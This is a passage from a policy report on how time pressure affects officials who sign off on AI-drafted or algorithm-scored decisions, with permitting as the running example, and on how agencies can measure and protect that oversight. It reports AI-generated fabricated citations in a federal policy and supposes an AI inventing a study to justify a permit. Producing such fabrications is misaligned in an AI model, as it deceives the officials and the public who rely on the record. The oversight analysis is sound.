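The 2012 paper used a somewhat larger sample of 337 drugs. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier to begin with, because straightforward drugs get through early. To account for this, Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing drugs for the disease and the company's experience. They also compared these drugs with ones approved at a similar point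 in the review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and reached the same conclusion. But reviewers may have had doubts about particular drugs that these measures don't capture.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last stage of review, when the agency settles the label and the risk-management plan. If so, many of these drugs deserved approval but needed better warnings. For the warehouse, the equivalent would be a permit that the Corps was right to grant but that included a restoration condition nobody had time to check.

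FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, who had disputed the 2008 findings, later helped test the question on the agency's own data. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, examined 219 drugs, of which 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings. They found no association between these problems and when in the review period a drug was approved. They concluded that such problems may not be detectable before a drug goes on sale. But with about 40 cases, their study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

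Another analysis, reported by HealthDay, found that drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so fast reviews are not necessarily careless. Some drugs probably get through quickly because the evidence for them is clear. Together, the studies make a deadline effect likely, but its size is very uncertain, and the sevenfold figure for withdrawals is the least reliable.

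*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, instead examined whether drugs as a whole became riskier after the 1992 law, and found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings before and after it. This is consistent with a deadline effect, because the fees also paid for more reviewers, who may have made most reviews better while the deadlines made some worse. The FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Federal permitting agencies are getting BAAJA's deadlines after losing staff, so they can't count on the same offsetting benefit.

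### Rushing when no rule requires it

Regulators also hurry to meet informal deadlines, such as the end of the year or a holiday. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied more than 8,000 drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. December accounted for nearly 19 percent of them, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the West.

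Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects in both the United States and the European Union, although the American estimate is only marginally significant with all controls included. In the United States, drugs approved just before Thanksgiving also had more reports. December drugs had even more reports in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in that month, which suggests that workload played a part.

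The holidays help to separate the effects of haste from those of difficulty, since a drug doesn't become riskier because Thanksgiving is near. The December drugs were no more novel chemically, and the difference remained after adjusting for the disease, the size of the market and priority status. This makes it less likely that regulators had saved their hardest cases for the end of the year. Cohen and colleagues also used US application dates to check whether companies had timed their applications to get a hurried review, and found no extra safety problems in drugs that were officially due in December.

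Their measure of safety has a weakness, because a popular drug generates more reports simply by having more users. The result held when they adjusted for usage in the United States, but they could not make the same adjustment for Europe.

A similar study of permits would need an outside check on whether each decision was right. The patent study could use European and Japanese decisions, and the drug studies could use reports from doctors and patients, but normally no second agency decides the same wetland fill application. Appeals, like complaints, mostly expose wrongful refusals, in planning and asylum as well as permitting. Cohen and colleagues note that researchers have found surges in court rulings and federal spending before deadlines, but a surge by itself shows only when decisions were made, not whether they were right.

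### Pressure favors the answer that takes less work

In both fields, approving an application was easier than refusing it. The law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it has to grant the patent, and granting one requires almost no explanation. Drug agencies get public credit for the number of drugs they approve. If they refuse one, the company and perhaps patients will protest at once, whereas the harm from an unsafe drug may take years to appear.

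Whether approval or refusal is easier for a hurried permit official depends on the rules. If the deadline clock starts only when an application is complete, the official can gain time by declaring it incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues observe that the FDA has a similar option, since a rejection before the deadline often just hands the work back to the company. The drug studies followed only approved drugs, so they can't show how often deadline pressure led to needless refusals. To learn how its deadlines affect decisions, a permit office would have to look at late requests for information as well as late approvals.

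An AI draft changes which decision takes less work. Patent examiners under time pressure made fewer obviousness rejections because those took hours to prepare. If an AI system had already written the rejection, signing it might take no longer than granting the patent. Time pressure would then make the examiner more likely to accept whatever the draft recommended, and if the system tended to recommend refusal, she would turn down more good inventions. This is a guess, because neither the examiners nor the drug reviewers had a finished draft to accept. AI could also help a hurried reviewer by taking over the writing and leaving her more time to search. The patent and drug studies are therefore good evidence that time pressure can change what officials decide, but weak evidence about the direction in which it would change the decisions of someone checking AI drafts.

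### When more time is not worth having

Delay does harm too. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the FDA's critics complained mainly that it took too long to approve drugs it would eventually approve, and organized patient groups were among those who wanted deadlines. Slow permit reviews can do the same kind of harm. If a factory needs a permit to replace an old boiler with a cleaner one, every month of review is another month of pollution from the old one.

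Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. For the low figure, they multiplied the extra reports of adverse effects by the share that involved a death, so they counted every suspected death as caused by the drug. They could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, and they acknowledge that if regulators are generally too cautious, a hasty review might do more good than harm. But they doubt that a sensible agency would relax its standards only in December.

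Much of the delay in a typical case occurs outside the review itself. A patent application can take several years to reach a final decision, but the examiner spends an average of only 19 hours on it. An agency in that position could shorten the wait considerably without reducing the time examiners spend on each application.

Adding the cost of delay to the earlier rule for escalation gives a test for whether more review is worthwhile:

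reduction in the chance of an error × harm of an error > cost of the reviewer's time + days of delay × cost of each day

Suppose 10 more hours of review on the warehouse file would cut the chance of a wrong determination from 4 to 3 percent, and an error would do $400,000 of harm. The added hours would prevent an expected loss of $4,000. If the reviewer's time costs $600 and the work delays the project five days at $1,000 a day, the total cost is $5,600 and the Corps should skip the extra review. If she can do the same work while the Corps waits for public comments, it delays nothing and is worth more than six times its cost. An agency can meet a calendar deadline, like those the NRC now works under, by cutting either waiting time or review time.

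## What records from deployed systems show

The patent examiners and drug reviewers had to reach their own conclusions, however rushed they were. Counselors at Poland's job centers started from a computer's conclusion and had about five minutes per jobseeker. The Polish government counted how often they changed that conclusion. Researchers have studied similar records from Sweden's employment agency and a Colorado child welfare office. None of these offices issues permits, and their software produced a score or a category rather than a written draft. But unlike most participants in the experiments, the people using it were officials making real decisions while handling full caseloads.

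### Almost no overrides in Poland

In 2014 Polish job centers began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups by "employment potential." The group determined what help a person could apply for. About a third of jobseekers were in the lowest group, which in practice got almost no help. The algorithm used 24 pieces of information, eight from existing records and the rest entered by a counselor during an interview.

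The counselor could change the result, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counselors did so for only 0.58 percent of profiles. Many knew they could, since 49.3 percent of counselors had changed at least one.

Changing a profile took more effort and carried more risk than accepting it. The counselor had to type a justification, the ministry could inspect every change, and the software displayed a warning that it was recording her actions. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff mostly lacked time to consider results in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

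Counselors certainly had little time. In 2014 the average counselor had 234 unemployed people to look after. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took no more than four minutes. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. At the national override rate, that office would have changed one profile every two or three working days.

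If the algorithm was wrong about even one person in ten, counselors corrected at most 6 percent of its mistakes. So few overrides could also mean that the algorithm was rarely wrong, but the job centers thought poorly of the system. AlgorithmWatch reported that in the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed. The state audit office found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination.

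Automation bias is a poor explanation for the Polish case because many counselors seem to have accepted results they didn't trust. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research focused on people's mental limits and neglected the policies, organizations, professional norms and technology around them. If she is right, teaching permit reviewers about automation bias would help little in an office where rejecting a draft means writing a memo that headquarters may read.

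Counselors could also influence a result without overriding it. Jobseekers could not see the answer options, so the counselor decided which option fitted what they had said. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so for homeless jobseekers one counselor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the only real problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought it was hygiene. In a later study, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) concluded that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

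Permit reviewers could do the same. Suppose an AI system requires a full drainage study for any fill above one acre, and a reviewer thinks this is excessive for a 1.1-acre project. If she enters the area as 1.0, the system will produce the draft she wants and she can sign it unchanged. The agency's log will record this as agreement, and nobody will learn that the rule was too strict or that the file contains a false number.

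Offices also differed. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes some clerks who treated the computer as the final decision-maker and others who used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. The national average of 0.58 percent could combine some offices that reviewed results seriously and many that hardly reviewed them.

Jobseekers in Poland had no right to appeal their profile, so there was no second check on the profiles counselors accepted. The government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019 because the constitutional court had ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law what data the tool used.

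### More overrides and worse results in Sweden

Swedish caseworkers overrode their algorithm far more often, and on average they would have done better to follow it. The working paper *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. The algorithm estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months, then recommended either an independent job search or a support program, such as coaching or training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the estimate behind it.

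The average caseworker departed from the recommendation in 13.5 percent of cases, 23 times the Polish rate. Caseworkers chose a program in 9.3 percent of cases where the algorithm recommended that the jobseeker search alone, but left the jobseeker to search alone in 53.7 percent of cases where it recommended a program. Some of these departures may not have been deliberate, because Rambjer often had to infer the decision from whether the jobseeker started a program within three months.

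Sweden's booking system made it possible to test whether the overrides helped. Jobseekers picked a time for a remote meeting, and the agency assigned a caseworker to it roughly at random. Each caseworker therefore saw a similar mix of people, but some overrode the algorithm much more than others.

Rambjer first looked at the people whom caseworkers left to look for work alone. The better a caseworker is at spotting who needs no help, the more of this group should find jobs. The share who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than Rambjer estimated it would have been if the algorithm had picked the same number of people. Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, although 71 percent did better than a random choice.

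They did worse than a mediocre algorithm, which by the agency's own count classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification. If Poland's algorithm was nearly as fallible, the counselors there should have found many errors to correct.

Overrides also seem to have lowered employment overall. Compared with following every recommendation, overriding at the average rate reduced the share of all jobseekers in full-time work after six months by about 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

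The most useful finding for permit offices concerns the reasons caseworkers gave. The agency required a reason only when a caseworker rejected a recommendation for job-search coaching and left the person to search alone. For each reason, Rambjer compared the share of these people who found work within six months with 55.6 percent, the share expected if caseworkers had chosen them at random.

| Reason for rejecting coaching | Jobseekers | Employment compared with random choice |
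|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start soon | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Caseworker expects her to find work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already gets help from an employer and union program | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Ineligible because she sits on a company board | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Jobseeker declined | 195 | −32.0 points |

Caseworkers did fairly well when they relied on their own judgment of a jobseeker's prospects, but much worse when they gave in to one who didn't want coaching, even though they had the right to insist. The comparison is rough because people recommended for coaching had been unemployed for at least six months and may have had different prospects from the average jobseeker. Still, the overrides that tended to work out were made for clearly different reasons from those that didn't, a difference the 13.5 percent rate could not show. If the Corps recorded reasons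 in the same way, it might find that reviewers were usually right to relax a condition because of new soil data and usually wrong to do so because the applicant complained.

Some caseworkers may have been pursuing equal access, which was not a goal of the algorithm. It recommended programs to 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of natives, a wider gap than Rambjer thought their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap to 15.3 versus 12.7 percent, mainly by sending more natives to programs. But more overriding was associated with lower employment among natives after six months, and with no clear difference for immigrants. Whether those overrides were mistakes depends partly on how much the agency values equal access. Permit reviewers face similar conflicts, for example between protecting a marsh and giving two neighboring landowners the same conditions.

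### Explaining away a score in Colorado

Override rates show what officials decided but not how they reached their decisions. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random subset of the reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal from home within two years.

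The tool closely resembled the one in Grimon and Mills's trial, in which access to a score reduced injuries. But in Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions.

The order of events probably contributed to this. Teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a provisional decision before they opened the score. This is a sensible protection against automation bias, and it seems to have worked, but it also gave the teams a decision to defend. They usually looked for faults in a score that differed from their decision, and the researchers never saw anyone question a score that matched it.

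Some of the caseworkers' explanations were good. For example, the algorithm used only past records, so its score could not reflect an injury described in the new report. Other explanations were wrong. Caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials. Scores in the middle of the range got the least attention, and one caseworker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means."

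Both changed decisions went from closing a case to acting on it. In one, an allegation of physical abuse lacked important details, and a score of 16 led a caseworker to argue that the team should take its doubts about the child's cuts more seriously. In the other, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 prompted them to alert the colleagues handling that case.

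Unlike the Polish counselors, these teams were not short of time, spending an average of 12 minutes on each report and up to 40. The transcripts don't record what later happened to the children, so they can't show whether the teams were right to dismiss the other scores. The caseworkers also knew researchers were filming them, which may have made them more careful.

Douglas County caseworkers sometimes rejected a score for reasons unrelated to how it worked. An agency looking only at the decisions might miss this and conclude that the caseworkers were admirably independent and the Polish counselors too obedient. A permit reviewer who has already decided to approve a warehouse could likewise dismiss a correct warning about a missing soil test, telling herself that the software always flags soil.

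### Editing drafts without a queue

The closest test to reviewing an AI-written permit document comes from Colorado's labor department. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the department on an AI tool for unemployment claims. Eight adjudicators worked through old claims in a secure test environment rather than a deployed system, with the AI in some weeks and without it in others. The AI drafted follow-up questions for the worker or the employer, much like a permit office's request for more information, but did not decide who should get benefits.

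The adjudicators used 22 percent of the AI's drafts without edits, discarded about 1 percent, and edited the rest. Members of the department's quality team, who did not know how each version had been written, strongly preferred the edited drafts to the AI's originals.

But adjudicators took an average of only four seconds less per questionnaire with the AI than without it, a difference that could easily be chance. On complex claims, they spent about as much time editing the draft as the AI had saved by writing it. The quality team also saw no reliable difference between the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote with AI and those they wrote alone. All eight adjudicators nevertheless rated the tool useful, and half believed it saved time.

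The participants had no backlog to clear, and this may have mattered a lot. In 56 percent of comparisons, the quality team preferred the questionnaires that participants wrote without AI to the ones the department had originally sent. It preferred the originals in only 26 percent. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, had more time to think, or taken more care because they were in a study. If time was the reason, the trial is good evidence that officials can improve AI drafts when they aren't rushed. It is also a warning to any permit office that has promised large time savings from drafting tools, because the easiest way to save time is to edit less.

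### Signatures that took about a second

Journalists and lawyers have uncovered cases in which a person formally approved a decision with little apparent scrutiny. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed denials in batches after software flagged a mismatch between a test and the patient's diagnosis. The same year, STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary set targets for keeping patients' rehabilitation stays close to the length an algorithm predicted. The Guardian reported in 2024 that officials using IPIC, an immigration tool at Britain's Home Office, had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one.

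| | Cigna | UnitedHealth | Home Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022 | Not published for the algorithm | Reported use in a removals caseload of about 41,000 people |
| Time per case | 1.2 seconds on average | Not published | Not published |
| Incentive | Denials saved money, and few patients were likely to appeal | A target of staying within 1 percent of the prediction | Accepting took less work than rejecting |
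| Organization's answer | The software sorts routine claims, and patients had already had the care | The algorithm is a guide and does not decide coverage | A person reviews every recommendation |
| Legal challenge | In March 2025 a federal judge let part of a lawsuit proceed | In February 2025 a federal judge let the contract claims proceed | Privacy International complained to the information regulator |

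The Cigna figures are the most damaging because they include how long the doctors spent on each denial. The doctors signed 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each, which took about 100 hours in total. No one can read a medical file in a second, so those signatures can't have reflected a judgment about individual patients.

Cigna's defense is still partly reasonable. If a health plan does not cover a certain test for a certain diagnosis, comparing the two codes may be enough to deny the claim. But then the doctor's signature adds no protection, and patients who believe a doctor considered their case are mistaken. Similarly, checking the width may be enough to reject a building plan with a stairway narrower than the building code allows.

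UnitedHealth's reported target could discourage disagreement even among employees with plenty of time. If the algorithm predicted a stay of 20 days, 1 percent would be less than five hours, so an employee who thought the patient needed three more days would miss the target on that case. Permit offices can create the same pressure without an explicit target like this. Denver, for example, could do so with its plan to judge its screening tool by the share of applications approved in the first round.

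The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. If so, the company was making serious mistakes, but the algorithm was not necessarily wrong 90 percent of the time. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The judge's 2025 ruling did not decide whether these allegations were true.

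The Home Office case is harder to assess because no public figures show how often officials reject the tool's advice or how long they take. Its requirement to give reasons only for rejections resembles the Polish rule and probably has some effect. But Swedish caseworkers also had to give a reason for rejecting coaching, and they still rejected it thousands of times. Having to write a reason may deter people mainly when they are also short of time or afraid of who will read it.

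These three cases are a selected sample, because reporters don't write about insurers whose doctors read the files, and patients don't sue over denials that a careful reviewer reversed. The cases show that a required signature can become a formality in a large organization, but not how often this happens.

### Invented studies in a federal policy

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new funding rules for programs to prevent teen pregnancy. The rules required every program to teach "body literacy" and cited seven articles in support. Two of the articles do not seem to exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Three more were attributed to real authors, but the journals named had never published them. Those authors had published similar articles elsewhere, which did not support the department's claims. One of these was about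 sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners.

Two counties and two organizations affected by the rules sued in July. On August 19, federal judge Cooper largely blocked the policy until a final ruling in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The judge described the apparently nonexistent or irrelevant studies as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations." That description of the errors does not establish that anyone at the department used AI, and the published accounts of the case identify no tool or user. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) refers only to "suspected" AI-generated citations and notes that federal health policy had relied on such citations before.

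The citations were only part of the reason for the ruling. The advocacy group Public Citizen quoted a passage in which the judge objected to criteria the department had not explained and called the policy "likely arbitrary and capricious." He did not restore about $67 million in grants the department had already ended, Common Dreams reported. As of September 1, the case was continuing and nobody had appealed.

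Whether a person or an AI wrote them, the false citations got through the department's checks. Checking all seven would have taken three and a half hours, at half an hour each. A lawyer for the plaintiffs checked them after publication. The department's reviewers had good reason to look closely, because the law reserves 75 percent of the program's money for approaches that rigorous studies have shown to work, and the department's notice conceded that there were almost no standards for teaching body literacy. Crosscheck argues that the false citations therefore appeared where the department most needed evidence.

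A permit could easily go wrong at the same point. If the Corps has to find that the warehouse company's restoration plan will work, and the file contains no good evidence for that, an AI system told to write the justification may make up a convincing study.

### Whether a permit case is known

There seems to be no publicly documented permit case in which a named official signed a determination containing a serious error that records traced to an AI draft. Schramm warned about fabricated citations in documents that agencies receive, but she named no cases.

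The absence of a known failure is only weak evidence that sign-off is working in permit offices. Most of their tools are new, and many only screen applications. By the time someone finds an error in a wetland permit, it could be hard to tell whether the AI or a person wrote the faulty condition, especially if the agency did not save the original draft.

The teen pregnancy case came to light within weeks because organized opponents had a reason to check seven footnotes and had lawyers who could do it. An environmental review may cite 300 sources, which would take 150 hours to check at the same rate of half an hour each. Opponents of a large pipeline might pay for that work, but for a two-acre fill behind a warehouse, the official who signs may be the only person who ever looks at the sources.

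## Measures that keep a sign-off effective

If nobody else will look at those sources, the agency needs another way to find out how many wrong drafts the official catches. Its ordinary records can't show this, because the agency doesn't know which of the drafts she signed were wrong. It can plant known errors in some drafts, or pay a second person to repeat some of her reviews.

### Planted errors

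Airports have planted errors for more than two decades. Software adds a picture of a gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the weapon was fictitious if she raised the alarm, or that she missed one if she let the bag through. Supervisors learn what share of the planted weapons she catches. Screeners also see many more weapons than passengers carry, which may help counter the tendency to miss rare things.

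A permit office could test its reviewers by planting errors in correct AI drafts, such as changing three acres of restoration to one, and putting the drafts in their queues. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 such errors, the best estimate of their detection rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 81 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but a test of this size can still reveal a large drop. In the imaginary office with six reviewers, the detection rate fell from 80 to 50 percent when the caseload doubled. Reviewers there would catch about 40 of 50 planted errors before the change and 25 after it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. To reliably detect a fall from 80 to 70 percent, the office would need around 300 planted errors in each test.

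Fifty errors are also too few to judge individual reviewers. Each of the six reviewers would see about eight errors. A reviewer who caught six of eight could have a true detection rate anywhere from 41 to 93 percent, so a ranking based on such scores would mostly reflect luck.

Planting errors is harder in permitting than in airports because a permit file is a legal record. A fake gun disappears from the screen once the screener responds. If a reviewer signs a planted draft and the office issues it, the warehouse company holds a permit that requires one acre of restoration, and the agency may not be able to revoke it. Even if the reviewer catches the planted error, it could confuse a court that later reads the file.

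The office could use copies of closed cases or invented applications instead, in software that cannot issue a permit. But a reviewer may recognize an old case, or notice that the applicant never answers the phone, and look harder than usual. As a compromise, the office could put the altered draft in the normal queue, hold whatever the reviewer signs for a day, and have a colleague swap in the correct draft for her to review. The office would keep test results outside the permit file and tell reviewers in advance that tests happen, but not when. Its lawyers would have to approve the arrangement, and each test would use up a day or more of the legal deadline. No permit office seems to have published results from such a test.

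The results also depend on which errors the office thinks of planting. Changed numbers are easy to plant and fairly easy to catch. Omissions, such as a deleted paragraph about an old inspection report, are harder to catch, so the office should count them separately. The best source of realistic errors is the office's own list of mistakes already found in reviews, inspections and appeals.

Reviewers need to be tested again after they have used the software for some time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, which found that people came to rely more over time on tools that gave them direct answers. When the tools later gave wrong guidance, these people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. But Spatola's advice to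 test whether users can still catch failures after repeated use is sensible, and planted errors are a practical way to do it.

### Repeating some reviews

Planted errors don't show how many real errors got through. To estimate that number, the office can draw a random sample of signed determinations and have a second reviewer decide each case again, without seeing the AI's draft or the first reviewer's decision. If a sample of 300 files contains no errors, the office can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of its determinations are wrong. If 1 percent were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 files with no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

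This assumes that the second reviewer catches every error. If she catches only 80 percent, the limit rises to about 1.25 percent. The two reviewers may also disagree without either being wrong, since careful people can set different conditions for the same marsh. A third person therefore has to decide which disagreements count as errors.

Second reviews take much more staff time than planted errors. If it takes five hours to read a file properly and check the result, 300 files take 1,500 hours, one reviewer's entire working year. An office short of time will be tempted to shorten the second reviews or choose easy files, and either would make the results look better than they should. Where the deadline allows, the office should do second reviews before it issues the permit, so that it can correct some mistakes as well as count them.

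Second reviews would also help the office interpret its override rate. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in public benefits for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, recommends that senior staff investigate if the rate at which caseworkers overrule the AI suddenly drops. Second reviews are the most direct way to learn what a drop means.

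### A first judgment before the draft

Some changes to the review could help reviewers catch more errors without adding staff. The best-supported change is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which wrong AI advice swayed people less if they saw it after making their own judgment. The experts who rated teaching videos before seeing an AI's ratings were also hard to mislead.

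The method has two drawbacks. When child welfare teams in Douglas County decided first, they then looked for reasons to dismiss any score that conflicted with their decision. The method also takes time. In the imaginary office, reading the file from scratch took three of the ten hours that reviewers used to spend drafting.

In a less demanding version, the reviewer would answer a few questions from the source documents before opening the draft. For the warehouse, the questions might be how many acres the company will fill, where it will restore wetland, and what evidence there is that restoration will work at that site. The third question could lead her to find the earlier failure even if the AI had missed it. If her answers differed from the draft, she would have to cite a document that settles the matter, whichever side she took. That would make it harder for her to dismiss a correct draft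 out of pride. She could still defeat the exercise by copying her answers from the company's summary.

### Links to the evidence

Linking each finding in the draft to its source makes checking faster. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to scrutinize the answer. A link that opens the wetland survey at the right page, with the relevant sentence highlighted, probably meets the first condition, but three paragraphs of the AI's reasoning probably don't.

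Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban similarly want staff to see what an applicant submitted as well as the AI's interpretation of it. They also recommend showing staff how confident the AI is. That seems risky for permits, given how often models report high confidence in wrong answers. The office could instead show how often it has found errors when checking drafts of that type.

Even with links, the software can cite the right source and misread it, as when Everstar's tool confused a reactor's safety limits with its operating ranges. Reviewers also have no link to follow when the draft omits something. The software could partly make up for this by listing every document in the file that the draft never cites. If the old inspection report were on that list, the reviewer would at least know it existed.

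The reviewer also needs to confirm that cited studies are real. In *Where AI Fits, and Where It Doesn't*, Sheridan (2026) reports that Schramm told an audience of environmental professionals not to use an AI output unless they could explain how it was generated, verify its sources independently and defend it in a public record. Ordinary software could help check sources by looking up each citation in a library database and flagging any it can't find. A person would still have to read the studies it finds to see whether they support the claim.

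### Making disagreement as easy as approval

The approval screen should let a reviewer edit the draft, return the application for more information or send it to a specialist with about the same effort as approving it. Polish job counselors had to justify every change but not their approvals, and they changed almost nothing. They were also short of time, so a better screen alone would not have fixed the problem.

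Letting reviewers edit the AI's output can also fail. The Greek teachers who could adjust a wrong score usually moved it only part of the way to the correct one. To avoid this with numerical conditions, the reviewer could enter the figure the rules require before seeing the AI's figure.

Requiring reviewers to give a reason when they agree with a draft, as well as when they disagree, makes approving less of an easy option. The reason could be one fact they checked outside the draft. If each reason takes two minutes to write, 9,000 cases a year would take 300 hours, or a fifth of one reviewer's time. A supervisor could discourage stock phrases by checking 50 of the reasons against the case files every few months.

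The reasons can also reduce the number of corrections reviewers have to make. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue, for example, that if an AI system regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should fix the system instead of expecting caseworkers to correct every decision. Similarly, if permit reviewers keep adding a drainage condition that the AI leaves out, the office should change the software. Otherwise, the condition will be missing whenever a reviewer is too busy to notice.

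### Time and caseload limits

All of these changes take time, so they will fail if caseloads keep rising. The simplest protection is a minimum review time, though it would do little beyond stopping the most blatant rubber-stamping. If the software blocked signatures for the first 20 minutes, nobody could sign permits as fast as Cigna's doctors signed denials. But a reviewer could leave the file open while she works on something else, and 20 minutes is too long for a private dock and far too short for a mine.

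A caseload limit is better because it addresses the cause. A reviewer with 1,500 hours a year who needs two hours per case can take 750 cases. The patent study supports this indirectly, since examiners with fewer hours per application granted more patents that foreign offices rejected. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff numbers and review time grow with the number of algorithmic decisions, and that agencies not reward speed. They acknowledge that little research exists on what effective oversight looks like in practice, so this is untested advice from experienced advocates.

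An agency that limits the number of cases per reviewer must still decide who gets which ones. Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested two ways of assigning cases to analysts who prepare sanctions against companies. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) followed 95 analysts and 1,405 cases in the second half of 2023, when the agency had hired dozens of temporary staff to clear a backlog. Managers assigned cases to 39 randomly chosen analysts. The other 56 received lists from an algorithm designed to maximize the number of completed cases while spreading the work evenly.

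Analysts finished about 40 percent of all cases by the end of the year. Those with the algorithm's lists were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a difference of that size would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. The trial also left managers with fewer analysts than usual, so they may have assigned cases more carefully than they normally would.

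Managers probably assigned cases better than the algorithm because they knew their staff. When managers assigned the work, an experienced analyst's case was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than an inexperienced analyst's. Under the algorithm, the gap was only 3 points, and most of the lost productivity came from complex cases. Making workloads more equal did not seem to help. A permit office should therefore probably limit reviewers' hours instead of their number of cases, and let a manager who knows the reviewers decide who gets the difficult wetlands applications.

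The agency also showed analysts a suggested completion date for randomly chosen cases. This raised on-time completion by about 4 percentage points, mainly in cases that managers had assigned. Permit offices might like this inexpensive way to speed up reviews, but the trial provides little evidence about whether it is safe. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no clear change in fines or appeals. They had also planned to count corrections to analysts' work, which would have measured quality better, but they could not.

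### What to do when detection falls

A limit that suits one year's drafts and staff can be wrong for the next year's, so the office also needs a rule that requires it to act on its own measurements. Suppose it plants 50 errors in drafts every six months and must act if reviewers catch fewer than 35. If their true detection rate is still 80 percent, the rule will trigger a false alarm about 3 percent of the time. If the rate has fallen to 50 percent, the rule will almost certainly trigger action.

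Deciding what the office must then do is harder, but a rule that only requires a meeting would change very little. Where the law allows, the office could slow intake by accepting some types of application only in monthly rounds. But most offices can't stop companies from applying, and BAAJA does not excuse federal agencies that miss deadlines because they are short of staff. Adding reviewers is more realistic if the office has already set aside money for them, perhaps from permit fees, and has trained people it can call on.

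Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies also be able to return quickly to a process without AI. This fallback would not work for the imaginary office. Its six reviewers could finish 750 cases a year when they did their own drafting, so with 9,000 applications a year they would be a year's work behind in about a month.

They also propose that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favor when a lack of timely oversight delays a decision. This is a good idea in public benefits, where a late caseworker means that a family gets food assistance it may not have been entitled to, and the program pays for it. In permitting, a wrong approval usually harms other people, such as those downstream of a filled marsh, so the idea has the same risks as other forms of approval by default.

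### When fewer gates are better

Reviewers would have more time for the warehouse if they didn't have to sign every rooftop solar permit. NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory, developed SolarAPP+, software that issues these permits automatically. By December 2024, NREL had handed it to a nonprofit foundation. A contractor enters the details of a home solar system, and the software checks them against the building and electrical codes. If the design complies, the contractor gets a permit at once. An inspector later visits the house with a checklist to see whether the installation matches the approved design.

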